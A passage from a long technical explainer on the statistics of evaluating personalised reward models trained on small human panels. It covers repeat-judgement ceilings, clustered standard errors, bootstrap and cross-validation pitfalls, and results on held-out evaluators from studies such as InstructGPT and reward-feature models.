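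Repeat rates from other studies are a rough guide at best. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 people in the United States repeated 17 tasks after a few weeks, and their answers matched by an average of 81.72%. That is almost the figure in the example, but the two-answer formula does not apply to it because some questions had numerical answers, with partial credit for near misses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when the original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. This task is much closer to a panel's, but the sample is tiny.

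Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the repeat rate. Toubia and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, whose simulated people matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The ratio is useful for comparing tasks, but it can exceed 100%. With two possible answers, a repeat rate of 82% and a ceiling of 90%, a perfect predictor would score 110%. Higashi found something similar when people arranged faces by similarity of personality. A model adapted to each person had a correlation of 0.338 with the 30% of that person's arrangements set aside for testing, compared with 0.309 for the person's remaining arrangements.

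The assumption that repeats are independent can fail in either direction. People who remember their earlier answers will repeat them more often, which makes the ceiling look too high, while changes of mind make it look too low for predicting what people thought at the time. The invented panel's repeat judgements must all come from after the discussion, because the discussion was meant to change the panel's judgements.

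A model that isn't given the evaluator's identity has a lower ceiling, because it can match only one side when evaluators disagree. In Inoshita's notation, its lowest possible error on a case is 1 − max p, where max p is the share of evaluators who give the most common answer. Agreement between evaluators does not limit models in general, since a model given the evaluator's identity can do better.

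Estimates of that lowest error are unreliable when they come from only a few evaluators. Suppose a large population splits 60% to 40% on a case, so the true figure is 40%. Three randomly chosen people would be unanimous 28% of the time, making the case look perfectly predictable, and the average estimate from three people would be only 24%. With twelve people it would be 36%. Inoshita studied a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, which had about 3.4 evaluators per text. The estimated share of one model's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method. The only claim that survived all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. Inoshita also recommends estimating the ceiling from one half of the evaluators and scoring the model on the other half, so that the same random variation does not affect both.

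### Why a majority verdict is steadier than one person's judgement

When people judge independently, some of their inconsistencies cancel out in the majority verdict. Suppose each of twelve people has a 70% chance of preferring the direct response. One person asked twice would give the same answer 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The majority verdict of all twelve, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be the same both times in about 86% of cases. If each person's chance is 58%, one person would repeat their answer about 51% of the time and the majority about 59%, so a narrow verdict could easily change on a second vote.

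Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured this effect by repeating a well-known exercise in which people rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words. They ran it twice, with 13 ratings per pair each time, and calculated how well the two runs agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ratings scored 0.574, while averages of 13 scored 0.940. They call the reliability of a combined judgement k-rater reliability, where k is the number of people. For averages of numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts it from the reliability r of a single rating:

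reliability of the average of k ratings = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives about 0.95, close to what they observed. They knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes between two answers, so a panel that wants this figure has to repeat the vote or simulate repeats by resampling its members' judgements.

A model can score 95% on the panel's majority verdicts even when no predictor could exceed 90% on individual judgements, so developers have to estimate the ceiling for the target they are scoring. Majority voting doesn't cancel out influences that panellists share after a discussion. Even if the same twelve people reach the same verdict when they vote again, a fresh panel might not.

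### Prolific's plateau at 66%

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* shows how hard it is to recognise a ceiling without repeated judgements. Prolific, which recruits people for research, asked members of the public in the UK and the US to talk to two anonymous AI models about whatever mattered to them and pick the better one. By June 2026 it had 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from a study of 23,707 people. Its best predictors used features of the conversations such as length, flattery and quality, and got about 66% of the votes right.

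Prolific tried three ways to improve its predictions. A language model that read both conversations and named a winner changed accuracy by about one point, even when it also saw the person's past reasoning. Sorting people into hidden types gave no improvement. Adding features based on another language model's explanations of people's choices made predictions 1.4 points worse. The score was still 66% when Prolific tested on evaluators it had held out of training.

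That last result is good evidence that the predictors were not relying on recognising people they had already seen. It is weaker evidence that knowing a person doesn't help, because Prolific had only about two votes per person, and only 2,386 people had made five or more comparisons. A model could learn little about most individuals, so holding them out removed little useful information. It would have far more data on a panellist who has judged 200 cases.

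The plateau also doesn't show that 66% is the most any predictor could achieve. For cases on which people are equally consistent, the two-answer formula gives a ceiling of 66% only if they repeat their choices about 55% of the time, since 0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55. If people repeated their choices 68% of the time, as the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, the ceiling would be between 68% and 80%. Prolific says the remaining errors could come from inconsistency within each person or from real information that its models missed, and that it still has to run the repeat study that would separate the two.

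Prolific sees support for a natural limit in a separate analysis, in which a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation in people's five ratings of each pair. The match with 66% is weaker evidence than it looks because the two percentages are on different scales. Random guessing would explain 0% of the variation but get 50% of two-way choices right. A few hundred repeated comparisons would be much better evidence, and a panel of twelve could supply 480 if each member judged 40 cases again.

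## Judging how certain a result from few people is

A reward model that gets 75% of one group's judgements right would score higher or lower with another group. Suppose the developers test the model on twelve evaluators from outside the panel, each of whom judges 200 cases that were not in training. The resulting 2,400 judgements are much weaker evidence about other people than they appear, because they come from only twelve people.

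### Variation between people and within them

Each prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the model is right 75% of the time, the variance of a single score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Part of this comes from differences between people. If the model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people, so that 65% for one person and 85% for another would not be unusual, the between-person variance is 0.10² = 0.01. The other 0.1775 is within-person variance, which arises because the model gets some of each person's judgements right and some wrong.

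If m evaluators give n judgements each, and everyone judges different cases, then

variance of the average accuracy = (0.01 + 0.1775/n) / m

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary from one group of evaluators to another. For twelve people with 200 judgements each, it is √(0.0109/12) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points.

| Test evaluators | Judgements each | Total judgements | Standard error (percentage points) |
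|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 2,400 | 3.0 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 |
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 1.3 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.9 |

Developers who treat the twelve people's 2,400 judgements as independent will report a standard error of 0.9 points, which would be right only if each judgement came from a different person. The judgements give about as much precision as single judgements from 207 different people. Collecting more from the same twelve would barely improve precision, because it reduces only the within-person part of the variance, which is already very small with 200 judgements each.

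### The error bound

Barreto and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Proposition 1. Developers draw m evaluators at random from a population and collect n judgements from each. For any one predictor c, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_D(c) − L_S(c)| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

L_S(c) is the predictor's average loss on the judgements collected, and L_D(c) is its expected loss over the population. The loss runs from 0 to 1. W is the within-person variance of the loss, averaged over people, and B is the variance between people's average losses. The term g is ln(2/δ). The loss the developers measure is unlikely to differ from the expected loss over the population by more than the right-hand side.

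As n grows, W/n shrinks towards zero but B stays the same, so with a fixed number of people the bound levels off above zero. Unlimited judgements from twelve people would show exactly how well the model predicts those twelve, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how well it predicts a thirteenth. As m grows, the bound shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even if each person gives only one judgement. For a fixed total number of judgements, the bound is smallest when each comes from a new person, though Barreto and colleagues accept that this is not always practical.

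In the example, the loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so B is 0.01 and W is 0.1775. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 23.4 percentage points for twelve people with 200 judgements each, 23.1 for the same twelve with unlimited judgements, and 4.6 for 120 people with 20 each. These figures are much larger than the standard errors because the bound holds for any pattern of losses with those variances, including very lopsided ones. The bound is more useful for planning a test than for reporting its result.

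Choosing evaluators at random means drawing each one independently from the population that the claim is about. Volunteers from one mailing list do not meet this condition if the claim is about a wider public, and neither do friends who sign up together or people who have discussed the cases. Increasing m does not correct for recruiting from the wrong population.

The bound also applies only to a predictor that the developers fixed before they saw the test judgements, so they can use it with judgements from fresh evaluators but not with those that trained the model. For a predictor fitted to the judgements, Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 2 limits how much worse it can be than the best one available. This limit has nearly the same form as the bound, but it is doubled, and g now grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors needed to approximate everything that training could have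 produced. If that number is a million, the limit for twelve people is above 1 even when both variances are zero, which is uninformative because losses between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

### When everyone judges the same cases

The calculation so far gave each evaluator different cases. If all twelve judge the same 200, and those 200 happen to be easy to predict, everyone's score rises together. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, uses a standard model for grids of this kind:

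X_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + ε_ij

X_ij is the result for person i on case j, μ is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the person, b_j is the effect of the case, and ε_ij is whatever is left over. For a full grid of R people and C cases,

variance of the average = σ_A²/R + σ_B²/C + σ_E²/(RC)

where σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E² are the variances of the three effects. Suppose that differences between cases account for 0.04 of the within-person variance of 0.1775, which leaves 0.1375. The standard error for twelve people and 200 shared cases is then √(0.01/12 + 0.04/200 + 0.1375/2,400), or 3.3 points. If they judge only 40 shared cases, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the cases contribute more of it than the people do.

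Which of these variances count depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the developers treat as a sample | Standard error with 12 people and 200 shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| New people, new cases | The people and the cases | 3.3 points |
| New people, the same 200 cases | The people | 3.0 points |
| The same 12 people, new cases | The cases | 1.6 points |

An organisation that treats its panel as an authority needs only the claim in the last row, so it can report a fairly precise result from twelve people. If it treats the panel as a sample, the same data give a much less precise result.

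### Resampling whole people and whole cases

The bootstrap estimates a standard error without first estimating each variance. Developers draw a new dataset from the one they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the accuracy. They do this thousands of times and see how much the results vary.

If researchers draw single judgements, they treat all 2,400 as independent and get a standard error of about 0.9 points, when the correct figure for new people and new cases is 3.3. Owen's method instead draws twelve people and, separately, 200 cases, then keeps the drawn people's judgements of the drawn cases. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count repeats. If a person is drawn twice and a case three times, that person's judgement of that case counts six times.

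Drawing single judgements can produce enormous errors in large datasets. Owen examined more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, where a typical rating shares its film with about 56,200 ratings. Drawing single ratings would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200.

Drawing people and cases separately is not exact either, and Owen cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can be exact for such grids. In large grids, this method slightly overstates the variance because it counts the leftover part about three times. With only twelve people, it also understates the between-person part by a twelfth. These errors nearly cancel in the example, where the method would give about 3.4 points. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes reliable as the numbers of people and cases both grow, but this does not guarantee that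 it is reliable for a panel of twelve.

### Three tables are very few clusters

A standard error from twelve people is itself uncertain. In the example, the twelve accuracy scores would have a standard deviation of about 10.4 points, but if scores follow a normal distribution, the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 18. To allow for this with twelve people, statisticians extend a 95% interval 2.20 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. An accuracy of 75% with a standard error of 3.0 therefore has an interval from 68% to 82%.

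The problem is worse when the evaluators have deliberated, because the table then becomes the unit to count, as the design effect showed. The earlier example had accuracies of 84%, 88% and 92% at the three tables, an average of 88%. The same data give very different intervals:

| Unit counted | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve people | 1.6 points | 2.20 | 84% to 92% |
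| Three tables | 2.3 points | 4.30 | 78% to 98% |

Economists have studied this problem because their data often come in clusters, such as schools or states. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to their methods, counting units that are too small generally leads researchers to find effects that do not exist, and the problem gets worse as each cluster supplies more data. Collecting more judgements from the same three tables would therefore make a false result look more convincing. Counting larger units is safer when there are many, but with few clusters the usual formulas give standard errors that are too small, "sometimes much too small". A cautious rule described in the guide is to calculate the standard error at each level and report the largest, which for the panel means the one calculated from the three tables.

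The guide also recommends recalculating the result with each cluster left out in turn, to see whether it depends on any one of them. For the earlier model that was 90% accurate for eleven panellists but only 30% for the twelfth, leaving out the twelfth raises mean accuracy from 85% to 90%, while leaving out any other panellist lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

### Why cross-validation scores move together

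Developers who cannot recruit new evaluators may train twelve models, each on eleven of the twelve panellists, and test each model on the panellist left out. The twelve scores are not independent, because any two of the models have ten training panellists in common. If one panellist's unusual judgements make the models trained on them worse, they affect eleven of the twelve scores.

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, explain that this overlap makes the usual standard error biased and often too small. They cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no formula for the variance is unbiased in every situation. The underestimate can be large when the dataset is small, contains outliers or is poorly fitted by the model, and all three may well be true of a panel's data.

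Holding out tables has the same weakness. With three tables, each model trains on two, so any two models share a training table. If the three scores come from cross-validation, the interval from 78% to 98% is therefore more likely to be too narrow than too wide. Testing one finished model on new evaluators avoids this problem.

### Comparing two models on the same people

The difference in accuracy between two models is often easier to measure than the accuracy of either one. Both models tend to do badly with people who are hard to predict, and this shared difficulty cancels out when developers subtract one score from the other.

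Suppose model A is 75% accurate and model B 72% accurate with the same twelve fresh evaluators on the same cases. Each score has an interval of more than six points either side, so the two intervals mostly overlap. Model A's lead for each person, however, is 8, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and −3 points. These differences have a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2.9, so the standard error of the mean is 2.9/√12 ≈ 0.84. The 95% interval for model A's lead runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, which is reasonable evidence that model A is better for people like these on these cases. To extend the claim to new cases, the developers should resample people and cases together and recalculate the lead each time, keeping both models' predictions for each judgement together.

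This works less well with cross-validation. Sivula and colleagues found that its uncertainty estimates are unreliable when two models make similar predictions, and that it cannot reliably detect small differences in small datasets. The errors can also be lopsided, which makes a symmetrical interval misleading. In one case, they compared a simple regression model with a version that had an extra term of no real value, and the errors stayed lopsided however much data they added. Panel developers make a similar comparison when they test a standard reward model against one with an added adjustment for each panellist. If the adjustments have little effect, twelve cross-validated scores are a poor way to tell which model is better.

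### How many people and cases a comparison needs

Several research groups have used simulation to work out how large a test must be. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a simulator to seven datasets of human ratings. They created an ideal model, whose answers followed the same distribution as people's, and a slightly worse copy, then checked how often a statistical test could tell the two apart. Even with 1,000 cases, they needed at least 25 ratings per case when they scored the models by mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's rating and people's average rating. That is at least 25,000 ratings in total, far more than most test sets have.

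*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. When people chose between categories, a total of 1,000 judgements or fewer could capture the spread of their answers, as long as more than ten people judged each case.

Both studies treated every judgement as independent of the same person's judgements of other cases. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. One of their datasets, DICES, has 350 conversations that 123 people all judged for safety, so it is a full grid like the invented panel's. Another, a collection of social media comments, has batches of 20 comments that the same people rated for toxicity. The researchers made an ideal model and a worse copy with a share of its answers changed at random, then looked for the smallest number of judgements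 that could reliably separate the two. They did this once by drawing people afresh for each case and once by keeping track of who had judged what:

| Dataset and score | Answers changed in the worse model | Judgements needed, people drawn afresh for each case | Judgements needed, people tracked across cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
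| DICES, mean absolute error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |

Here accuracy means matching the most common answer to each case, and mean absolute error compares the spread of answers. For mean absolute error with 30% of answers changed, the DICES total stayed at 1,000 judgements, but the best number of people per case rose from 40 to 100.

The direction of these results is convincing because it follows from the same arithmetic as the standard errors above. The ratios are rough because the researchers tried only nine totals between 100 and 50,000. The fivefold increase for toxicity could be anything from twofold to tenfold. They also had to create large groups by drawing the same people repeatedly, which they acknowledge is a poor substitute for recruiting more. None of the simulations included deliberation, which would make people's judgements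 more alike and raise the numbers further.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated evaluations of 100 documents with three judgements per summary, varying only the number of evaluators who shared the work, from 3 to 75. The chance of detecting a real difference between two systems dropped sharply when few evaluators took part.

### More people per case or more cases

Some of the advice on dividing a rating budget seems contradictory. Homan and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, it was better to collect more ratings per case than more cases, up to about 100 ratings per case. But in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of how to rank translation systems, one rating for each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

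The disagreement comes mostly from differences in what the researchers were scoring. An average over many cases can be accurate even if the figure for each case is not. Halving the number of cases to get an extra rating on each doubles the part of the variance that comes from the cases, and the extra ratings don't reduce that part. A score that compares the model with people's average rating of each case, however, needs those averages to be accurate. On the case that split seven to five, 58% preferred the direct response, but with twelve randomly chosen people that share has a standard error of 14 points. With 100 people, the standard error would be 5 points.

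Homan and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own simulation. When they compared two models by counting the cases on which each came closer to people's average rating, adding cases helped more than adding ratings per case. A small error in the average rarely changes which model is closer, so reducing that error helps less.

A hundred cases may be enough to settle a yes-or-no question but not to rank several models that all pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human evaluators, with three judgements per case. Models that passed with 300 cases had usually already passed with about 100, but the score that decided whether they passed still changed by up to 0.05 between 200 and 300 cases.

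For the average accuracy of a reward model with new people on new cases, Owen's formula shows how to spend 2,400 judgements, using the same variances as before:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 120 people all judge the same 20 cases | 4.6 points |
| 12 people all judge the same 200 cases | 3.3 points |
| 24 people all judge the same 100 cases | 3.0 points |
| 120 people judge 20 each, spread evenly over 200 cases | 1.8 points |
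| 120 people judge 20 each, with no case repeated | 1.3 points |

Adding people is a mistake if it leaves too few cases, as the example of 120 people judging 20 shared cases shows. The best full grid for these variances has about 24 people, but spreading different cases among many people is much better than any full grid. Panellists have to share cases to discuss them, but developers can give each fresh evaluator a different selection because evaluators judge alone. A test of how opinion divides on each case still needs many people to judge the same cases.

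### What a panel of twelve may report

Before reporting a margin of error, developers should decide whether the claim is about these people or others, and count the people or tables accordingly. For twelve people, this leads to the following rule:

| Result | May the developers report it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy for these twelve people on new cases | Yes, with an interval that reflects the number of cases, and with all twelve individual scores |
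| Accuracy for other people recruited in the same way | Only as a wide range, calculated from the twelve people's scores, or from the table averages if they deliberated |
| One model's lead over another | Yes, if they calculate it person by person, or table by table after deliberation, and the interval excludes zero |
| The better of two models that make nearly the same predictions | No |
| Accuracy for a subgroup with three members on the panel | No, because the interval would extend about 26 points either side |
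| How a wider population would divide on a single case | No |
| Any claim about new people with a margin based on 2,400 independent judgements | No |

Developers who need a narrower interval for new people have to recruit more participants. With the variances in the example and each person judging different cases, an interval of three points either side would require about 49 people making 200 judgements each, or 83 making 20 each. The larger group would do much less work overall, making 1,660 judgements instead of 9,800.

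## What tests on unseen evaluators have found

Several research groups have measured how much accuracy a model loses on people whose judgements were not in its training data. Ordinary reward models, which ignore who is judging, often lose little. Models that learn about individuals can be much more accurate than ordinary ones for people in the training data, but they generally lose that advantage with new people unless each one first supplies some judgements.

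### InstructGPT's held-out evaluators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who judged responses. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgements of four groups and tested it on those of the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of judgements by people in the held-out group and 72.4% of judgements by people in the training groups.

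These reward models' input did not identify the evaluator, but their predictions could still fit the known evaluators slightly better, because those people's judgements went into the average that the models learned. Memorisation could also explain some of the 2.8-point gap, if the 72.4% includes comparisons used in training.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The formula for repeated judgements also applies to two different people, and it implies that the best model that ignores who is judging would score between 73% and 84% on comparisons like these. The reward models scored 69.6%, so they could still improve at predicting the judgements of both known and unseen evaluators.

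The unseen evaluators in this test were similar to the known ones in ways that a member of the public would not be. They had passed the same screening, followed the same detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

OpenAI also hired a separate set of evaluators from the same suppliers, without screening them, and asked them to compare the finished models' responses. These evaluators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, which is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage did not depend on the tastes of the original 40 contractors. However, those contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and most evaluators will notice when one model is that much better. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups and on prompts where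 people disagree about the right behaviour, which are the prompts a panel mostly discusses.

### What identity and demographics add

*Beyond Demographics* compares known and unseen evaluators on five datasets, in which 2,614 people in the United States made 147,297 judgements of 21,632 texts. They rated the intimacy of tweets, the sentiment of other tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of conversations with a chatbot.

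The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of each text. They compared four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text and the person's age, gender, race and education
- the text and a number that identified the person
- the text, the demographic details and the number

They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points. They scored the predictions with macro-averaged F1, which gives every possible rating equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common rating.

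On new texts rated by known evaluators, demographic details improved the model's predictions in all five tasks. Each evaluator's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. The number also helped the model predict the spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about.

For the test on unseen evaluators, the researchers held out a fifth of the people for testing and another tenth for tuning. The gains from adding an evaluator's ID number or demographics to the text became negligible. This is expected for the ID number, since the model never saw it in training. The result for demographics is more surprising, because an unseen evaluator has the same age, gender, race or education as many known ones. If people of a certain age tended to find blunt emails rude, the model could have learned this from the known evaluators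 and applied it to the unseen ones.

Most of the texts in this test, including all 350 conversations in the safety data, also appeared in training with other people's ratings. The version given only the text could therefore learn roughly how people rated each one. Demographics could then help only by explaining differences between people, and they explained almost none of those differences.

### How a demographic profile can identify a person

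To find out why demographics had helped with known evaluators, the researchers looked at people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and at people who had one of the most common combinations. In the intimacy data, for example, only one person was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less, while 16 were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree.

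In these datasets, demographics greatly improved the predictions for people with unique profiles, but gave no consistent or substantial gain for people with common ones. A unique profile identifies one person, so the model can learn how that person rates texts. When 16 people share a profile, the model can learn only what they have in common.

The researchers also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. This could explain some of the difference between the two sets, but not why demographics failed with new people, many of whom would also have had rare profiles.

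Almost any panel would have this problem. Two genders, five age bands, three education levels and four ethnic groups make 120 combinations. If all were equally common, about eleven of the twelve members of the invented panel would have a unique profile. A reward model given these details could become more accurate on new cases without learning anything about age, gender, education or ethnicity. The developers could discover this by holding out people as well as cases.

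Demographic groups may still differ in their opinions despite this finding. Suppose 65% of younger people and 52% of older people prefer the direct response to the question about a parent's drinking. The best guess for anyone in either group is "direct", so knowing someone's age cannot raise accuracy on that case. If the two groups are the same size, knowing age would improve log loss only from 0.679 to 0.670. F1, like accuracy, depends only on the model's best guess for each judgement, so a real difference between groups can leave it unchanged.

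*Beyond Demographics* cites two studies with different results. In one, by Fleisig and colleagues, adding demographics to the text improved predictions, while adding identifying numbers made them worse. In the other, Gordon and colleagues' jury system did much better with identifying numbers and demographics together than with demographics alone. The paper's own experiments covered only four characteristics and evaluators from one country. Characteristics closer to the subject might work better. For example, in a case about a parent's drinking, having grown up with an alcoholic parent may matter more than age or education.

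### Little loss is not the same as a gain

*You Are What You Annotate* reports that performance falls only minimally on unseen evaluators, which seems at first to conflict with the other findings. It describes a language model with a vector for each person, a list of numbers that training adjusts to represent that person's habits. The table gives the accuracy of one model, BERT base, on the five datasets with more than 50 evaluators.

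| Task | Known evaluators, text alone | Known evaluators, with personal vector | Unseen evaluators, text alone | Unseen evaluators, with personal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Emotion | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| What a sentence implies | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

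The "minimal" loss is the difference between the last two columns. On four of the tasks, the personal vector made predictions for unseen evaluators worse by a point or less. A second kind of vector, built from a person's ratings of other texts, lowered accuracy on sentiment more, from 43.9% to 37.0%. The personal vector did not improve predictions for new people over the text alone on any of the five tasks. In both papers, then, information about known individuals was very useful for predicting those individuals' judgements but did not help predict strangers' judgements.

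With the personal vector, the model's accuracy on sentiment was 60.2% for known evaluators and 40.8% for unseen ones, a fall of 19 points. The text-only model also scored about three points lower in the test on unseen evaluators, so part of the fall probably reflects the different division of the data. The other 16 points are the 13 that the vector added for known evaluators plus the three it took away for unseen ones.

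Panel developers should therefore report four scores, covering the personal model and the case-only model, each with known and unseen evaluators. If they report only the personal model's scores, readers cannot tell whether its information about individual evaluators helps with new ones. If they report only that the loss with unseen evaluators is small, readers may assume some of the benefit carried over.

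How a model is told who the evaluator is also affects its accuracy. In *You Are What You Annotate*, writing an identifying number next to the text lowered accuracy in predicting known evaluators' sentiment ratings from 47.1% to 39.2%. In *Beyond Demographics*, which used sentiment ratings from the same original dataset, a written number helped a much larger model considerably. Developers who find no benefit from identity should try a second method before concluding that their panellists all judge alike.

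### Testing with adaptation examples

A model can learn about an unseen evaluator from adaptation examples, the few judgements that the evaluator supplies before the test. Developers who use adaptation examples should report how many each evaluator supplied.

For the test, developers first divide the people, so that nothing from the unseen evaluators influences the shared part of the model. They then divide each unseen evaluator's judgements into an adaptation set and a test set. In the invented panel, they could hold out the third table and 40 cases, as before. Each of the four panellists at that table has also judged the other 160 cases, which can supply the adaptation examples. The procedure for each panellist is:

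1. Predict the panellist's judgements of the 40 held-out cases with no adaptation examples.
2. Draw one of the panellist's other 160 judgements at random, adapt the model to it and predict the same 40 again.
3. Do the same with 3, 5, 10, 30 and 50 examples.
4. Repeat the draws many times, because a single small set may be unusually helpful or misleading.
5. Plot average accuracy against the number of examples, with the case-only model's accuracy as a horizontal line.

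The adaptation examples come from cases that the known panellists judged in training. This is realistic, since developers would probably give every newcomer the same standard set of questions.

The point for zero examples shows how the model treats a complete stranger, so the plot should always include it. The earlier model of people's liking for direct advice gives an idea of how the rest of the curve might look. Half of all people choose the direct response 95% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time. The model knows this from its training, but does not know which kind of person it is dealing with. If it makes the best use of each judgement, its accuracy on the person's next one is:

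| Adaptation examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 83% |
| Unlimited | 84% |

One judgement provides most of the benefit because there are only two kinds of people and every case raises the same issue. Real people differ in many ways at once, and any one case reveals only some of these differences, so the benefit grows more slowly as judgements are added.

### Reward-feature models

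Barreto and colleagues designed the reward-feature model for this kind of adaptation. It calculates person h's score for a response y to a prompt x as

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

φ(x, y) is a list of the response's features, which the model learns and which are the same for everyone. The weights w_h show how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the direct response is two points higher than the neutral one on a feature resembling directness and one point lower on a feature resembling caution. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 would have a score difference of 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 in favour of the direct response, and so a 79% chance of preferring it. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the difference would be −0.7 and the chance 33%. The learned features have no names, although developers can try to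 interpret them afterwards.

During training, the model learns the features and every known evaluator's weights together. To adapt to a new evaluator, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that evaluator's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which needs far less data than training a whole reward model.

The main experiment used simulated people. The researchers defined 13 properties of a response that a computer could measure, such as its length and the number of adverbs. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, and always chose the response with the higher total. The reward-feature model did not have access to these properties and had to learn features of its own from the choices of 60 known evaluators. The researchers then tested it on 500 unseen ones. A case-only reward model scored 62.6%, and the reward-feature model scored:

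| Adaptation examples | Accuracy for unseen evaluators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five examples or fewer, the adapted model did worse than the model that ignored identity. Adaptation can help even with so few examples, as the model of people's liking for direct advice improved from the first one. That model started from what was typical of everyone and adjusted by a sensible amount after each judgement. Developers can do something similar by starting each new evaluator at the known evaluators' average weights and penalising large departures from them. A new evaluator with no examples would then get predictions much like those of a case-only model.

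Most of the improvement came within the first 30 examples. Across five runs, the 99% confidence interval at 30 examples extended about eight points either side of the estimate, so the small differences between 30, 50 and 90 examples mean little. The lead over the case-only model is much clearer.

The researchers also tested whether adaptation alone could produce this lead. They refitted the last layer of the trained case-only model to ten judgements from each new person, but its accuracy barely changed, at 62.9%. Features learned without the evaluators' identities were apparently little use for telling people apart, so developers who plan to adapt a model later need to keep those identities in the training data from the start.

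Two more complicated methods with a shared non-linear layer scored only 55.4% and 52.4% with ten examples. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when the prompt included ten of a person's earlier choices. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models judged responses by their own standard instead of using the examples. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may use examples better.

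Simulated people suit the reward-feature model unusually well because their preferences are a weighted sum of features and they never contradict themselves, so a model could in principle predict their judgements with 100% accuracy. Real people's preferences may not fit a weighted sum as well, and a real person would reverse some of their thirty judgements on another day.

A second experiment was a little more realistic because it used existing reward models as evaluators. Developers had trained these on human preferences, so each one represented the average opinion of some group of people. The researchers used eight reward models on one dataset and ten on another. They held out each in turn, trained on the rest and adapted to the held-out model with 50 examples. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the case-only model in most of these tests.

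Before this experiment, however, the researchers kept only the cases on which the eight evaluators split five to three or four to four. They did this because the reward models agreed so often that there was little to distinguish them. On the remaining cases, a case-only model can match at most 62.5% of the judgements. The usual filter does the opposite and discards close cases. Keeping only close cases is a reasonable way to test whether a method can learn individual differences, but it exaggerates how much the method would help on an ordinary mixture of cases.

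### LoRe and PAL

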